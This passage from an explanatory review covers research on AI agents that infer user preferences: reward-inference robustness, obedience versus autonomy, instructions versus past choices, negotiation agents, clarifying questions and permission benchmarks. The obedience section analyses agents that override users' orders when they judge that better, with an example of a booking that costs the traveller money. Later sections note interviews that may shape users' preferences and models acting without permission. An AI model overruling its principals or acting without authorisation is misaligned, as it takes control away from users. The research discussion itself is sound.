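| 2 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 0 |
| 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.0004 | 1 |

The top row is the earlier example with the wrong β. That error matters only if the agent compares A with an outside price. In the bottom row, the agent gets the order backwards, but the person hardly cares.

Let f be the human model that the agent assumes and g the way the person really behaves, each of which turns a reward function into a policy. The agent sees g(R) and looks for a reward function R′ with f(R′) = g(R). Skalse and Abate call f "ε-robust" to g if every such R′ satisfies d(R, R′) ≤ ε. They also require that f can produce every policy that g can, and that f would itself identify the reward function to within ε if it were correct. For the Boltzmann model, all this holds exactly when

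g(R) = f(t(R)), with d(R, t(R)) ≤ ε for every R

for some change t to the reward function. In other words, the person must behave just like a Boltzmann chooser with slightly different wishes. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses a similar condition and proves that the learned reward then works in new environments about as well as the person's own behaviour does, apart from the usual sampling error. The traveller who never thinks about the free flight doesn't meet the condition, because they behave like someone with very different wishes.

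It is not enough for the person's behaviour to be close to the model's. To guarantee a small error whenever the two policies differ by at most δ, people with very different wishes must behave noticeably differently:

if d(R₁, R₂) > ε, then the distance between f(R₁) and f(R₂) is greater than δ

Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous human model, including the Boltzmann model, meets this condition for any ε below 1 and any δ above 0. In such a model, someone who very slightly prefers A behaves almost the same as someone who very slightly prefers B, though their rankings are opposite. This alone need not worry a user much, as the bottom row of the table shows.

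Their result about discounting is more troubling. If the agent has even a slightly wrong γ, the Boltzmann model is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. Suppose a person's true γ is 0.90 and the agent assumes 0.95. Suppose also that two items are added to the person's reward function, a gain of 90 for taking some step and a loss of 100 for the step that must follow. The pair is worth 90 − 0.90 × 100 = 0 to the person, so they behave as before. But the agent values it at 90 − 0.95 × 100 = −5. The agent can't tell from behaviour whether the pair is there, yet under its own γ the two reward functions differ by 5. If the items are ten times larger, the difference is 50, so no single estimate can be close to all the possibilities. Large enough items will produce the same problem however close the two values of γ are. Any error about what the person's actions lead to, such as how often a connection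 fails, has the same effect.

Hong and colleagues' bound for short-sighted people is consistent with this. They inferred one number, such as the reward at the goal, so their reward functions could not include a gain and a loss that cancel out. If θ could include such a pair, changing its size would not affect the behaviour. The curve of log-probability would be flat in that direction, so c would have to be 0 and there would be no bound. More than one value of θ would also explain the data equally well, which would violate their other condition.

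Skalse and Abate disagree with Hong and colleagues mostly about which reward functions the agent should consider possible. Skalse and Abate object that a unique best explanation is rare in real problems, and that Hong and colleagues do not establish whether log-concavity normally holds. They also admit that their analysis covers the worst case and that ruling out some reward functions might avoid it. For a travel agent that weighs a few familiar attributes, Hong and colleagues' assumptions seem more realistic. But a short list of attributes gives a stable answer only by excluding other explanations, and the correct explanation may be one of those excluded.

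### Options the person never considered

The sum in the Boltzmann formula runs over all the options, so the agent also has to know what the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because they did not notice a cheaper, larger bag. An agent that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. A traveller who books from the first page of search results could mislead an agent in the same way.

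Freedman and colleagues simulated people who chose the best available route across a grid containing lava. An agent with the wrong list of available routes inferred how much they minded the lava and the length of the trip. Regret here is the reward this agent lost compared with one that had the right list, so negative regret means the mistake helped.

| Could the person choose the best route? | Error in the agent's list | Mean regret |
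|---|---|---|
| Yes | Some real options missing | 0.04 |
| Yes | Extra options | −0.04 |
| Yes | Both | −0.001 |
| No, it was only on the agent's list | Extra options | 0.228 |
| No, it was only on the agent's list | Both | 2.059 |

Median regret was zero in every row, so the high averages come from a minority of very bad cases. The worst occur when a person picks the best option they have, but the agent assumes they had other options that were all better. For example, someone with only two bad routes takes the one with slightly less lava. If the agent assumes they could also have taken several shorter routes with even less lava, it infers that they enjoy lava and long trips.

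The small positive and negative averages in the top two rows mirror each other because swapping the two lists turns one error into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that such errors do no harm on average if the person would choose the same thing from either list and each pair of lists is as likely as its reverse. Real mistakes seldom meet both conditions. In a separate test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and this alone produced a regret of 0.666.

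The researchers suggest that when in doubt, an agent should assume the person had many options, because the worst cases occur only when the agent's list leaves some out. But assuming too many options is also a mistake. The agent in the peanut example made it, and that type of error had an average regret of 0.228. An agent that can record what was on the traveller's screen does not need to guess which options the traveller had.

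### Following orders or acting on an inference

An agent with an imperfect picture of someone's wishes also has to decide what to do when they give an order that doesn't fit the picture. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied an agent that receives an order at each step, infers the person's wishes from all the orders so far, and then either obeys or does what it thinks is better. They call the average benefit of using its own judgment the autonomy advantage:

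Δ = average of [R(what the agent does) − R(what the person ordered)]

If the person sometimes gives poor orders and the agent's model of the person is correct, the best agent has a positive Δ because it leaves out the person's random inconsistency, as Goldberg's formulas did when they outperformed psychologists. An agent that always obeys has a Δ of zero, so an agent can improve on the orders only by sometimes disobeying them. The more erratic the person is, the larger the agent's eventual advantage, but the longer it takes to learn what the person wants.

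An agent may wrongly overrule a person if its model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose an agent considers only price and travel time. A traveller orders a $1,150 flight that lands at 6 p.m., although an equally long one costs $1,000 and lands at 11 p.m. The agent treats the order as a mistake and buys the cheaper ticket. The traveller misses the last train and pays $220 for a taxi, so the agent's decision has cost them $70. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, agents with missing features disobeyed too often and could leave the person worse off than an agent that simply obeyed.

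Irrelevant extra features were much less harmful. They made the agent more obedient because it had more ways to explain an order as sensible, and Δ stayed positive. The researchers therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few. This means giving up some of the stability that a short list of attributes provides, but in their simulations the extra features did not stop the agent from eventually learning the right weights.

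An incorrect β did less damage than a missing feature. An agent that picked the weights under which the orders were most probable took the same actions whatever β it assumed, because a wrong β only rescales the weights. An agent that combined the orders with prior beliefs could act differently, because β affects how much the orders count relative to those beliefs. The second agent does better when its assumptions are correct, but Milli and colleagues found a case for using the first agent's method because a wrong β affects it less.

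They also proposed a way for an agent to detect that it is missing features. An agent that picks the most probable weights after a single order should nearly always agree with that order, because some set of weights will usually make it the best choice. The order for the 6 p.m. flight is an exception, because if the agent assumes that people prefer lower prices, no weights on price and travel time can justify paying $150 more for an equally long flight. In the researchers' test, the agent obeyed the first ten orders and checked, for each one, whether it would have made the same choice based on that order alone. If it agreed with well under 100% of them, it kept obeying. In simulations, this agent did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

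A failed check does not show the cause. The traveller may care about the last train, or may not have seen the cheaper flight. Δ measures only the value of the result, so a good score does not mean the traveller allowed the agent to override an order.

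## Agents given instructions compared with agents shown past choices

A user can tell an agent what they want or show it their past choices. The traveller who asked for the cheapest flight gave an instruction, and could also have shared a year of bookings. Ellis and Huang tested which method helps an AI model better predict a person's next choices.

### Thirteen choices, an instruction and thirteen more choices

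The 267 people in the study first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. One pair offered $3 for certain or an 80% chance of $4. They saw five summary figures for every lottery, including its average payment and its smallest prize. Then they wrote an instruction for an AI agent that would choose for them in similar problems. They could look back at their earlier choices as they wrote, and they had to spend at least a minute on the page.

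They then made 13 new choices. The researchers did not tell them that the agents would be scored against these choices, so nobody had a reason to choose in line with what they had written. Ellis and Huang then set up two agents for each person, both running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. One received only the instruction and the other only the 13 earlier choices. The table shows how often each agent matched the person's new choices, along with three other predictions for comparison.

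| What the prediction used | Match rate |
|---|---|
| No information about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instruction | 71% |
| An instruction that an AI wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices themselves | 74% |
| A standard formula for risk aversion, fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

An agent that knows nothing about a person can still reach 65% because some lotteries appeal to nearly everyone. One of the new pairs, for example, offered either a 50% chance of $3, a 20% chance of $2 and a 30% chance of $1, or a 30% chance of $2 and a 50% chance of $1. The instruction added 6 points to the 65%, and the choices added 9.

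The agent therefore learned 50% more about the person from the choices than from the instruction, but the practical difference is small. Over 100 such decisions, an agent shown the choices would decide about three more the way the user wanted. An April 2026 version of the paper, with 147 people, reported a similar gap, with 71% for the instruction and 75% for the choices.

An agent shown two well-selected choices out of the 13 did as well as one given the instruction. Two choices between lotteries can reveal little more than roughly how much risk someone will accept, so the typical instruction probably conveyed little more than that.

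The test also favoured agents shown past choices, because many of the new pairs were slight variations on the old ones, and two were old pairs with every prize multiplied by ten. These agents could often find the most similar old pair and copy the answer. Instructions should be most useful when new decisions are unlike the old ones, as when a traveller who has only booked work trips plans a honeymoon, but the experiment did not test that.

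### A formula with two numbers

The formula in the table is a version of expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk. It gives each amount of money x a utility u(x), and values a lottery by the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities p:

EU = Σ p·u(x), where u(x) = x^(1−ρ) / (1 − ρ)

The number ρ measures risk aversion. At ρ = 0 the person cares only about the average payment, and as ρ rises, each extra dollar adds less utility, so a gamble on a bigger prize becomes less attractive. (When ρ is 1, a logarithm replaces the fraction.) The formula uses the Boltzmann model for the randomness in people's choices, with EU as the reward and μ in place of β.

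Ellis and Huang fitted ρ and μ to each person's first 13 choices. In the April version, 82% of people had a ρ between 0 and 1. Among them, the median ρ was 0.35 and the median μ was 5.9.

With those values, the utility of $3 is 3.14 and that of $4 is 3.79. An 80% chance of $4 has an expected utility of 0.8 × 3.79 = 3.03, slightly less than the 3.14 for a certain $3, so the formula predicts that this person takes the $3 about 66% of the time.

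A formula with two numbers per person did about as well as the AI model shown the same choices, so the model probably missed little in the data. Many of the choices it got wrong were probably unpredictable. By the April estimates, the median person had a clear favourite, meaning a lottery they would pick more than 75% of the time, in only 8 of the 13 pairs. In the other five, the same person might well choose differently the next day, so no agent is likely to come close to 100%.

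### Why the instructions did worse

The instructions might have scored lower because people wrote them badly or because the agent interpreted them badly. To find out, Ellis and Huang had Claude write a description of each person's preferences from the 13 choices, with the same information and directions that the person had received. An agent that saw only this description reached 73%. A written description can therefore convey nearly everything the choices reveal, and the agent can use it.

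The April version includes more direct evidence that people had trouble writing the instructions. When the researchers used each person's instruction to predict the 13 choices that person had just made, only 69% of the predictions were right. People could look at their choices as they wrote but still did not describe them well. Instructions that fitted a person's old choices better also tended to predict their new ones better, with a correlation of 0.47.

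Not every AI model wrote good descriptions. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 both wrote the descriptions and made the predictions, the results were no better than with people's own instructions. GPT-5.4 did better when it used Claude's descriptions, which also shows that a model other than Claude could understand them.

The participants may not have tried very hard, because getting one more prediction right was usually worth a few cents. The researchers paid out a single lottery, drawn from one of four sets of 13 decisions, only some of which depended on the instruction. Someone telling an agent how to invest their savings would presumably take longer. The participants also wrote in a blank box, whereas Morris and colleagues got much of their accuracy by giving people a list of attributes to rate. The 71% therefore applies to quick, free-form writing, and a better form might raise it.

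### The common ratio effect

Some people's choices are harder to put into words than others'. Take the choice between $3 for certain and an 80% chance of $4, and divide both probabilities by four:

| | Safer lottery | Riskier lottery |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $3 for certain | 80% chance of $4 |
| Second choice | 25% chance of $3 | 20% chance of $4 |

Many people take the certain $3 in the first choice and the 20% chance of $4 in the second. This is the common ratio effect, and it conflicts with expected utility theory. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, taking the $3 means that

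u(3) > 0.80·u(4)

Multiplying both sides by 0.25 gives

0.25·u(3) > 0.20·u(4)

so the same person should take the 25% chance of $3. No value of ρ can make the formula favour the safer lottery in one row and the riskier one in the other.

The experiment also looked for the related common consequence effect. People first choose between $3 for certain and a lottery with a 75% chance of $3 and a 20% chance of $4. Both options contain a 75% chance of $3. Replacing that chance with nothing in both options produces the choice in the second row of the table. By the theory, this should not change anyone's preference, but it often does.

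In the April data, 76% of people showed at least one of the four patterns or its reverse. Both agents predicted these people less accurately than the rest, and the difference was larger for the agent with the instruction. Each additional pattern was associated with a match rate 4.4 points lower for the agent with the instruction and 2.2 points lower for the agent with the choices. For an otherwise average person with none of the patterns, the estimated match rate is about 78% for either agent. With three patterns, it is 64% for the agent with the instruction and 72% for the agent with the choices.

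A likely reason is that people write down one rule for decisions they make in two different ways. Suppose someone takes the certain $3 and then the 20% chance of $4. If they write "play it safe", the agent will get the second choice wrong. If they write "go for the higher average", it will get the first wrong, since an 80% chance of $4 is worth $3.20 on average. "Take a sure thing if there is one, otherwise go for the bigger prize" would fit both choices, but the writer has to notice the pattern first. Even this rule would have given little guidance on the new lotteries, because none offered a sure thing. The closest was a 95% chance of $3. An agent shown the earlier choices at least has examples of both halves of the pattern, whether or not the person is aware of it.

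Some of these patterns must be due to chance. For the median person in the earlier calculation, the formula gives a 66% chance of taking the certain $3 and a 54% chance of taking the safer lottery in the second row. Someone whose choices followed the formula, including its randomness, would therefore show the common ratio effect about 30% of the time (0.66 × 0.46). But this randomness should make people harder to predict from their choices as well as from their words, so it doesn't easily explain why the instructions lost more.

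### Picking the better agent

After writing their instructions, participants chose whether the agent given those instructions or the agent shown their past choices would act for them in part of the experiment. They picked the agent that later did better for them 56% of the time, which is no better than chance.

In the April version, 59% picked the agent shown their past choices. The others expected the agent given their instruction to do better by 7.3 points on average, but it did worse by 4.1. Few of them seem to have wanted control for its own sake, since 85% of all participants picked an agent they believed was at least as good as the other, and only 12% gave any reason unrelated to performance. When they explained their pick, 77% mentioned the AI's abilities, but only half mentioned their own ability to communicate, which was the weak point.

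The agent shown past choices did better for 46% of people, the agent given instructions did better for just over a quarter, and the two did equally well for the rest, so handing over past choices is not the better option for everyone.

Thirteen decisions per person are too few to show reliably how many people are better off giving an agent instructions. Suppose that the agent shown past choices had the same three-point advantage for everyone, and that the two agents disagreed on a quarter of the decisions, as they did in the April data. If luck on each decision were independent, the agent given instructions would still do better for about 31% of people, the agent shown past choices would do better for 47%, and the two would tie for 22%. The actual split is not far from this. A person whose instructions did better this time may therefore have been lucky, and the same luck limits how often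 anyone could have picked the better agent. Still, always picking the agent shown past choices would have worked better than people's own picks, because that agent won about five of every eight comparisons that did not end in a tie.

### When words and choices conflict

In the April version, Claude matched 72% of decisions when it had both the instruction and the past choices, compared with 75% when it had only the choices. One might expect an agent with both to do at least as well, because it can ignore the instruction wherever the instruction is less reliable than the choices.

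The loss came from cases where the user's words and past choices pointed to different lotteries. In the full sample of 267, Claude followed the words in 67% of these conflicts and GPT in 49%, so agents with the same information about a user can act differently depending on which model they run on. Since there were only two lotteries, one source had to be right in every conflict. In the April data, a four-point gap spread over a quarter of the decisions means that the past choices were right in about 58% of conflicts.

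In a test of prediction, Claude was wrong to trust the user's words over their past choices. With a real user, there are good reasons to favour the words, and Ellis and Huang accept that this may be desirable for safety. A traveller who writes "no overnight layovers" after years of accepting them may have changed their mind or may be setting a limit. The old bookings can't show which, but booking another overnight layover would go against the request in either case. A vague remark such as "I like good value" deserves much less deference. A sensible agent would treat a clear prohibition as binding and use past choices to interpret vague phrases, but none of the lottery experiments tested this approach.

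### One goal and hundreds of playbooks

Lottery choices depend on taste, so a person may write a poor instruction because they don't know their own taste. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra removed that difficulty by giving everyone the same goal. Participants wrote instructions for agents that would haggle over a used 2020 Toyota Camry with 45,000 miles on it. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could get a similar car for $22,000, so any price in between would split a $4,000 gain between them. Without a deal, neither gained anything.

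Each person wrote a "strategic playbook" for the buyer's side and another for the seller's. The researchers showed them good and bad examples and let them run as many trial negotiations as they liked before submitting. The final agents then bargained with other people's agents. Each person's bonus was the average of their two gains divided by 1,000. Someone whose buying agent paid $19,500 and whose selling agent got $19,500 would have gained $2,500 and $1,500, for a bonus of $2.

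Outcomes varied at least as much when agents bargained as when people bargained with each other directly. If agents simply pursued the goals they received, everyone's agent should have done about equally well, apart from the randomness of the language model. Because the researchers tested each set of instructions against many opponents, they could tell consistently good instructions from lucky deals. They found that who wrote the instructions often mattered more than the information or code the agents shared.

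In their slides for the study, Imas and colleagues report that the writers' personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation in outcomes, while embeddings of the instructions (lists of numbers representing the text's content) explained 63%. The text of the instructions was therefore a much better guide to how well an agent would do than the writer's personality or background.

eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, a summary by a company that sells simulated customers, gives more figures from the study. It puts the number of people who wrote playbooks at 299 and the number who bargained in person at 304. According to eLLMo, the identity of the two writers accounted for about 73% of the variation in how agents divided the money, and the variance was 16.5% higher than among people. Even splits fell from about 35% of deals between people to about 14% between agents. Women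 did worse than men when they sold in person, but their selling agents did better than men's, although the agents had no information about anyone's gender. The company has an interest in the idea that instructions matter, so these numbers deserve some caution, but they agree with the abstract and the slides.

Imas and colleagues use the term "machine fluency" for the ability to instruct an AI agent so that it pursues one's own objective effectively. People can lack this skill even when they know what they want. All the participants wanted the largest gain and could have said so in a sentence, but many did not tell their agents how to get it, such as what to offer first or when to walk away. The drop in even splits suggests that people also leave out fairness. Somebody who bargains in person may settle for half because it seems fair, without thinking of fairness as one of their instructions.

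A good bargaining style is also hard to specify in one line. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a competition in which people wrote and refined instructions for bargaining agents, which then held more than 120,000 negotiations. Warm agents reached deals more often, and dominant agents took a larger share when they reached one. A user who tells an agent to be tough has therefore chosen better deals over more deals, perhaps without realising it.

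Imas and colleagues report in their slides that better models did little to make up for poor instructions. Anthropic's *Project Deal*, where the choice of model did matter, gave 69 employees $100 each and had Claude interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell, how much they would pay and how their agents should behave. Agents with instructions based on these interviews then traded the employees' real belongings. In two of the four runs, as The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* explains, each person had an even chance of getting a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. The stronger model got better deals, and the people with the weaker one did not notice. A better model may help less when the other side has it too, which could explain why the two studies' results differ. In neither study could users easily tell from a finished deal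 how well their agent had represented them, because they never saw the deal a better agent would have made.

### An adviser, a coach or a delegate

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) studied how much control people want to keep when an agent already knows their objective. In the study, 243 people played a trading game in groups of three. Each player held coloured chips and privately knew what each colour was worth to them. Players took turns proposing trades, such as seven red chips for three green ones, which the other two could accept or decline. The researchers paid players according to how much they gained.

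Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same AI system. As an adviser, the system suggested a move, which the player could change. As a coach, it commented on a move the player had already planned. As a delegate, it made the move itself, and the player could not veto it. Players decided on every turn whether to use the help. Afterwards they said which kind they would want if they played again.

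| Help available | Share of possible gains that groups achieved | Players who preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 21% |
| Adviser | 54.3% | 44% |
| Coach | 56.3% | 15% |
| Delegate | 62.1% | 19% |

Players thus preferred the adviser, which hardly improved their results, to the delegate, which seemed to improve them most. Those who liked the adviser often mentioned how well it worked, and some also valued making the final decision. One wrote, "I also like that I still have full control." But players sent the adviser's proposed trade unchanged only 71% of the time, and Zhu and colleagues think the players' edits removed some of the most valuable but complicated offers. With the coach, players kept their own original offer 70% of the time.

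The evidence for the delegate is weaker than it looks in the table. If the delegate had no effect, a gain as large as 8.4 points would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Correcting for the three kinds of help tested raises that to about 10%. In addition, the figure for groups without help comes from an earlier experiment with 72 different people.

It is also not clear that players made a mistake by keeping control. In the delegate games, players who never used the delegate to propose a trade gained slightly more on average than those who did, 21.8% of the possible total compared with 20.1%. Players without any AI in their game had gained 17.9%. The delegate proposed larger trades that left more for the other side, so people could benefit from their neighbours' delegates without handing over any decisions of their own. This could explain the differences, though they are uncertain too. Players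 also had reason to be careful, because they could not veto the delegate's moves and had not been told that it was better at the game than people usually are.

The score may also leave out something the players cared about. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), which introduced the game, found that people seem to trade by "unwritten" fairness rules, and Zhu and colleagues mention a preference for one-for-one chip swaps. Players with this habit miss possible gains, and a delegate that ignores it earns more. But a player who thinks trades should be even has a tacit decision rule about how to treat other people, and the delegate had no information about that rule, although it knew exactly what each chip was worth to the player.

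## Agents that ask before they act

Ellis and Huang's agents could use only what a person had already written or chosen. An agent that can ask questions can try to learn the rest, but it has to decide what to ask and whether the answer is worth interrupting the person.

### A five-minute interview

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had the language model GPT-4 interview people for five minutes and then predict their decisions. The interviews covered which online articles a person would like to read, when (if ever) it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a form should accept. The researchers told GPT-4 to ask whatever would reveal the most beyond the answers it already had. Each person got one kind of question:

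| Kind of question | Example |
|---|---|
| An invented case to judge | Would you read this article about fusion cuisine? |
| Yes or no | Do you enjoy articles about health and wellness? |
| Open-ended | What are your hobbies, and why do you like them? |

Other participants had up to five minutes to write a paragraph about their preferences. For the articles, two more groups labelled real news items as interesting or not. Li and colleagues picked the items at random for one group and chose them to cover different topics for the other. In all, 388 people took part.

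Each participant then judged 16 articles, 28 situations involving bread or 54 email addresses as test cases. GPT-4 read what the person had said and estimated the probability that they would answer yes to each case. Its score was the probability it had given to the person's real answer, so an estimate of 0.8 scored 0.8 if the person said yes and 0.2 if they said no. The researchers measured how far this score had risen after each minute of the interview and added up the gains, so methods that learned quickly did better.

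By this measure, open-ended questions did better than written paragraphs and labelled examples for articles and emails, and about as well as paragraphs for the bread question. Part of the lead came from speed. In Li and colleagues' final version, published in 2025, interviews still generally led when only the score after five minutes counted, but often by too little to rule out chance. People found the interviews no more mentally demanding than writing, and usually less demanding when they only had to judge cases or answer yes or no.

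The people who wrote paragraphs tended to overestimate how much they had covered. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how well they had covered their taste in articles at 5.3 before seeing the test cases and 3.9 afterwards. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. For emails, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with people's paragraphs than with no information about the writers.

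GPT-4 is long out of date, so these scores are mainly of historical interest, but researchers have built on the method. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) describes one successor, STaR-GATE, which rewards a model during training for asking useful questions. Other successors are meant to calculate which question to ask, and whether to ask at all.

### What a question is worth

Suppose an agent can buy a cheap flight with a long layover or a direct flight. The cheap flight is worth 10 to a traveller who accepts the layover and −30 to one who doesn't. The direct flight is worth 4 either way, and a question costs 2 in time and annoyance. If there is a 70% chance that the traveller accepts the layover, the average results are:

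- Buy the cheap flight: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2
- Buy the direct flight: 4
- Ask, then buy the right one: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 − 2 = 6.2

The agent should ask. If the chance is 95%, however, it should buy the cheap flight without asking, because buying yields 9.5 − 1.5 = 8, while asking yields 9.5 + 0.2 − 2 = 7.7.

The value of a question is the amount by which its answer is expected to improve the decision:

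value of a question = average value of the best choice after the answer − value of the best choice now

Asking is worth 8.2 − 4 = 4.2 at 70%, which is more than the cost of 2, but only 9.7 − 8 = 1.7 at 95%. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built an agent that estimates this value for several possible questions. It asks the one whose value most exceeds its cost, and acts once no question is worth asking.

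The agent has to estimate the 70%, and may get it wrong. If it puts the chance of acceptance at p, it expects 40p − 30 from the cheap flight, 4 from the direct one and 6p + 2 from asking. Asking looks best when p is between about 33% and 94%. If the true chance is 70%, the results are:

| Agent's estimate | What it does | True average result |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Buys the direct flight | 4 |
| 50% | Asks | 6.2 |
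| 90% | Asks | 6.2 |
| 95% | Buys the cheap flight | −2 |

An error of 20 points in either direction makes no difference here. But the agent that estimates 95% loses 8.2 points compared with asking, while the agent that estimates 30% loses only 2.2. The agent that estimates 95% also skips the question that would have exposed its mistake.

Dong and colleagues checked how well two language models estimated such probabilities. The estimates were reasonably accurate in an animal-guessing game but less so in medical diagnosis. Even so, their agent matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One test was similar to the flight example. The agent saw five of a user's earlier flight choices, could ask about the user's preferences, and then predicted which of three new flights the user would pick.

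The agent did worse when the penalty for asking a question was higher. At the highest penalty in one guessing game, it scored −0.96, whereas an agent that never asked scored 0. The calculation assumes that every question carries the same penalty, although people may tire of repeated prompts. It also assumes that the user replies, but users of Electric Elves often didn't.

### Acting first and taking corrections

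Sometimes it is better to let the user correct a mistake than to ask first. Suppose the traveller sees the booking immediately and can have the agent exchange it for the direct flight, with the trouble of the exchange reducing the value of the outcome by 3. Buying the cheap flight first then has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (4 − 3) = 7.3, compared with 6.2 for asking. An agent with a fixed rule to ask whenever it is less than 90% sure would still ask, because the rule doesn't account for how much harm a mistake would do.

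*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that compares asking now with acting now and being corrected later. On household tasks where it couldn't rely on corrections, the agent satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specially to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. In a question-answering task where corrections were easy to make, it often found no benefit in asking. Ordinary reasoning models asked for fewer clarifications as the researchers raised the models' reasoning effort.

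The users in these tests were language models playing people, and real people may give less helpful corrections. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) had 19 people play users who had asked an agent for a plan, such as a dispatcher who needs delivery routes. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact needed to correct it, compared with 7% for a simulated user. The participants were reading facts from notes, and someone with a real stake in the plan, such as a traveller facing 27 hours in an airport, might say more. Still, an agent that relies on corrections should allow for users who reject a plan without saying what is wrong with it.

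### Choosing the right question

*BED-LLM* (2025) describes an agent that asks the question it expects to reduce its uncertainty the most. This can lead it to ask about things that hardly matter. Suppose the traveller is equally likely to want a window or an aisle seat, and booking the right one adds 1 point. Asking about the seat removes more uncertainty than asking about the layover, because the agent is less sure about the seat (50–50) than the layover (70–30). But the answer improves the booking by only half a point on average, well below the penalty for asking.

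Tang and colleagues tested whether current models can tell which missing facts matter to a plan. In each of 43 planning tasks, the agent had to work from incomplete records, and a simulated person, modelled on the 19 participants, held the missing facts. The researchers used an exact planning program to work out which facts changed the best plan. In a task about planning rides for two vehicles, Vehicle 1's 10:00 return deadline changed the best plan, but Vehicle 2's 10:40 deadline, which sounds just as important, did not.

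The four models tested produced unworkable first plans 5–28% of the time when they got all the facts at the start, and 58–98% of the time when they had to ask for them. The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the matching facts that didn't. On most of the largest tasks, this small difference disappeared. The strongest model, GPT-6.1 Sol, asked roughly 11 questions per task there but found only 37% of the facts that mattered.

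The simulated person in the test answered only questions about particular objects, so an agent could not learn anything by asking the natural question, "Any other constraints?" A real dispatcher might have answered it, especially if the agent had also named some general categories, which helped in Bond and colleagues' experiments.

### When questions shape the answers

A serious objection to interviews is that they may create the preferences they are meant to discover. Li and colleagues could not have detected this from their scores alone, because people judged the test cases after the interview. If GPT-4 had talked them into new opinions, its predictions would have looked more accurate.

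The researchers therefore compared people who had been interviewed with people who had only written a paragraph. For each test case, the share who answered yes was about the same in both groups. This is evidence that the interviews did not strongly push answers in one direction, but they could have moved some people towards yes and others towards no without changing the share. The paragraph writers had also just spent several minutes thinking about the subject, so the comparison does not show what people would have said with no preparation.

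Slovic's work on preference reversals gives reason to expect some influence. An agent could ask whether the traveller would "accept a 27-hour layover to save $120" or "spend a night in an airport to save $120", and might get different answers. If the answer is wrong 15% of the time, in the sense that the traveller would decide otherwise when looking at the two flights, asking yields only

0.595 × 10 − 0.045 × 30 + 0.36 × 4 − 2 = 4.04

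at a 70% chance of acceptance. (The three probabilities are for a correct yes, a mistaken yes and any no.) This is hardly better than the 4 from buying the direct flight without asking.

Not all influence is harmful. A question about layovers may make a traveller think about them for the first time, and the agent asks it to prevent a bad booking. To guard against harmful influence, an agent can reasonably check an answer against real options before acting on it. The participant who wanted only .com and co.uk addresses changed position as soon as a .edu address appeared, which is also a reason to include concrete cases in an interview.

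An agent can also get a distorted picture of a user by keeping its questions on one subject. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with the open-weight model Mixtral, one user mentioned liking post-apocalyptic fiction and got more than ten questions about it. When the user asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral asked about articles on how running builds resilience in emergencies. The user's answers may all have been honest, but Mixtral learned little from them about what else the user liked to read.

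### Questions about permission

In the flight example, the agent buys at once when it is 95% sure the traveller would accept the layover. But, as Chen and colleagues argued, a preference is not an authorisation, so an agent may need to ask even when it is fairly sure of the answer.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests whether models recognise such cases, using 156 short scenarios that each contain an instruction, some background and a proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. For example, a user says "Clean up generated files in my Downloads folder." Moving a generated image to the Trash, where it stays recoverable for 30 days, is reasonable. Deleting it permanently under the same instruction is more doubtful.

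These two scenarios form one of 48 matched pairs that are meant to differ in one feature. Ten models judged every scenario five times. The table shows how much less often they chose to act when that feature changed.

| What changed | Fall in how often models acted, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The user had not asked for this action | 78 to 100 |
| The action could not be undone | 17 to 63 |
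| A mistake would cost more | 0 to 65 |
| Other people would see the result | At most 17 |

The figures for undoing and cost are rough because 13 of the 24 pairs they are based on also differed in some other way.

Three computer-science students also labelled the scenarios, and the models often disagreed with them. The models acted in 20–59% of the cases where most of the students would have held back, depending on the model, and held back in 19–29% of the cases where most would have acted. Yet the models were stricter than the students about actions nobody had requested. When a user asked only for a review of calendar conflicts, none of the models moved a meeting, though most of the students would have let the agent do so.

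The students are a small group and often disagreed with each other, so their majority is a weak guide to what users in general want. A high rate of agreement with them also does not require attention to the features that matter. To show this, after seeing the scenarios, Pochampally wrote a crude rule that looks for risky words and phrases suggesting missing information. The rule agreed with the students on 69% of scenarios, a higher rate than eight of the ten models, but it changed its decision in only 9 of the 48 pairs. The models' tendency to act shifted in the expected direction in 46–71% of the pairs.

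Wording also affected how often the models acted. When Pochampally gave them the same decisions in five equivalent formats, the share of decisions on which a model acted varied by 4 to 53 percentage points.

### Judging an action and carrying it out

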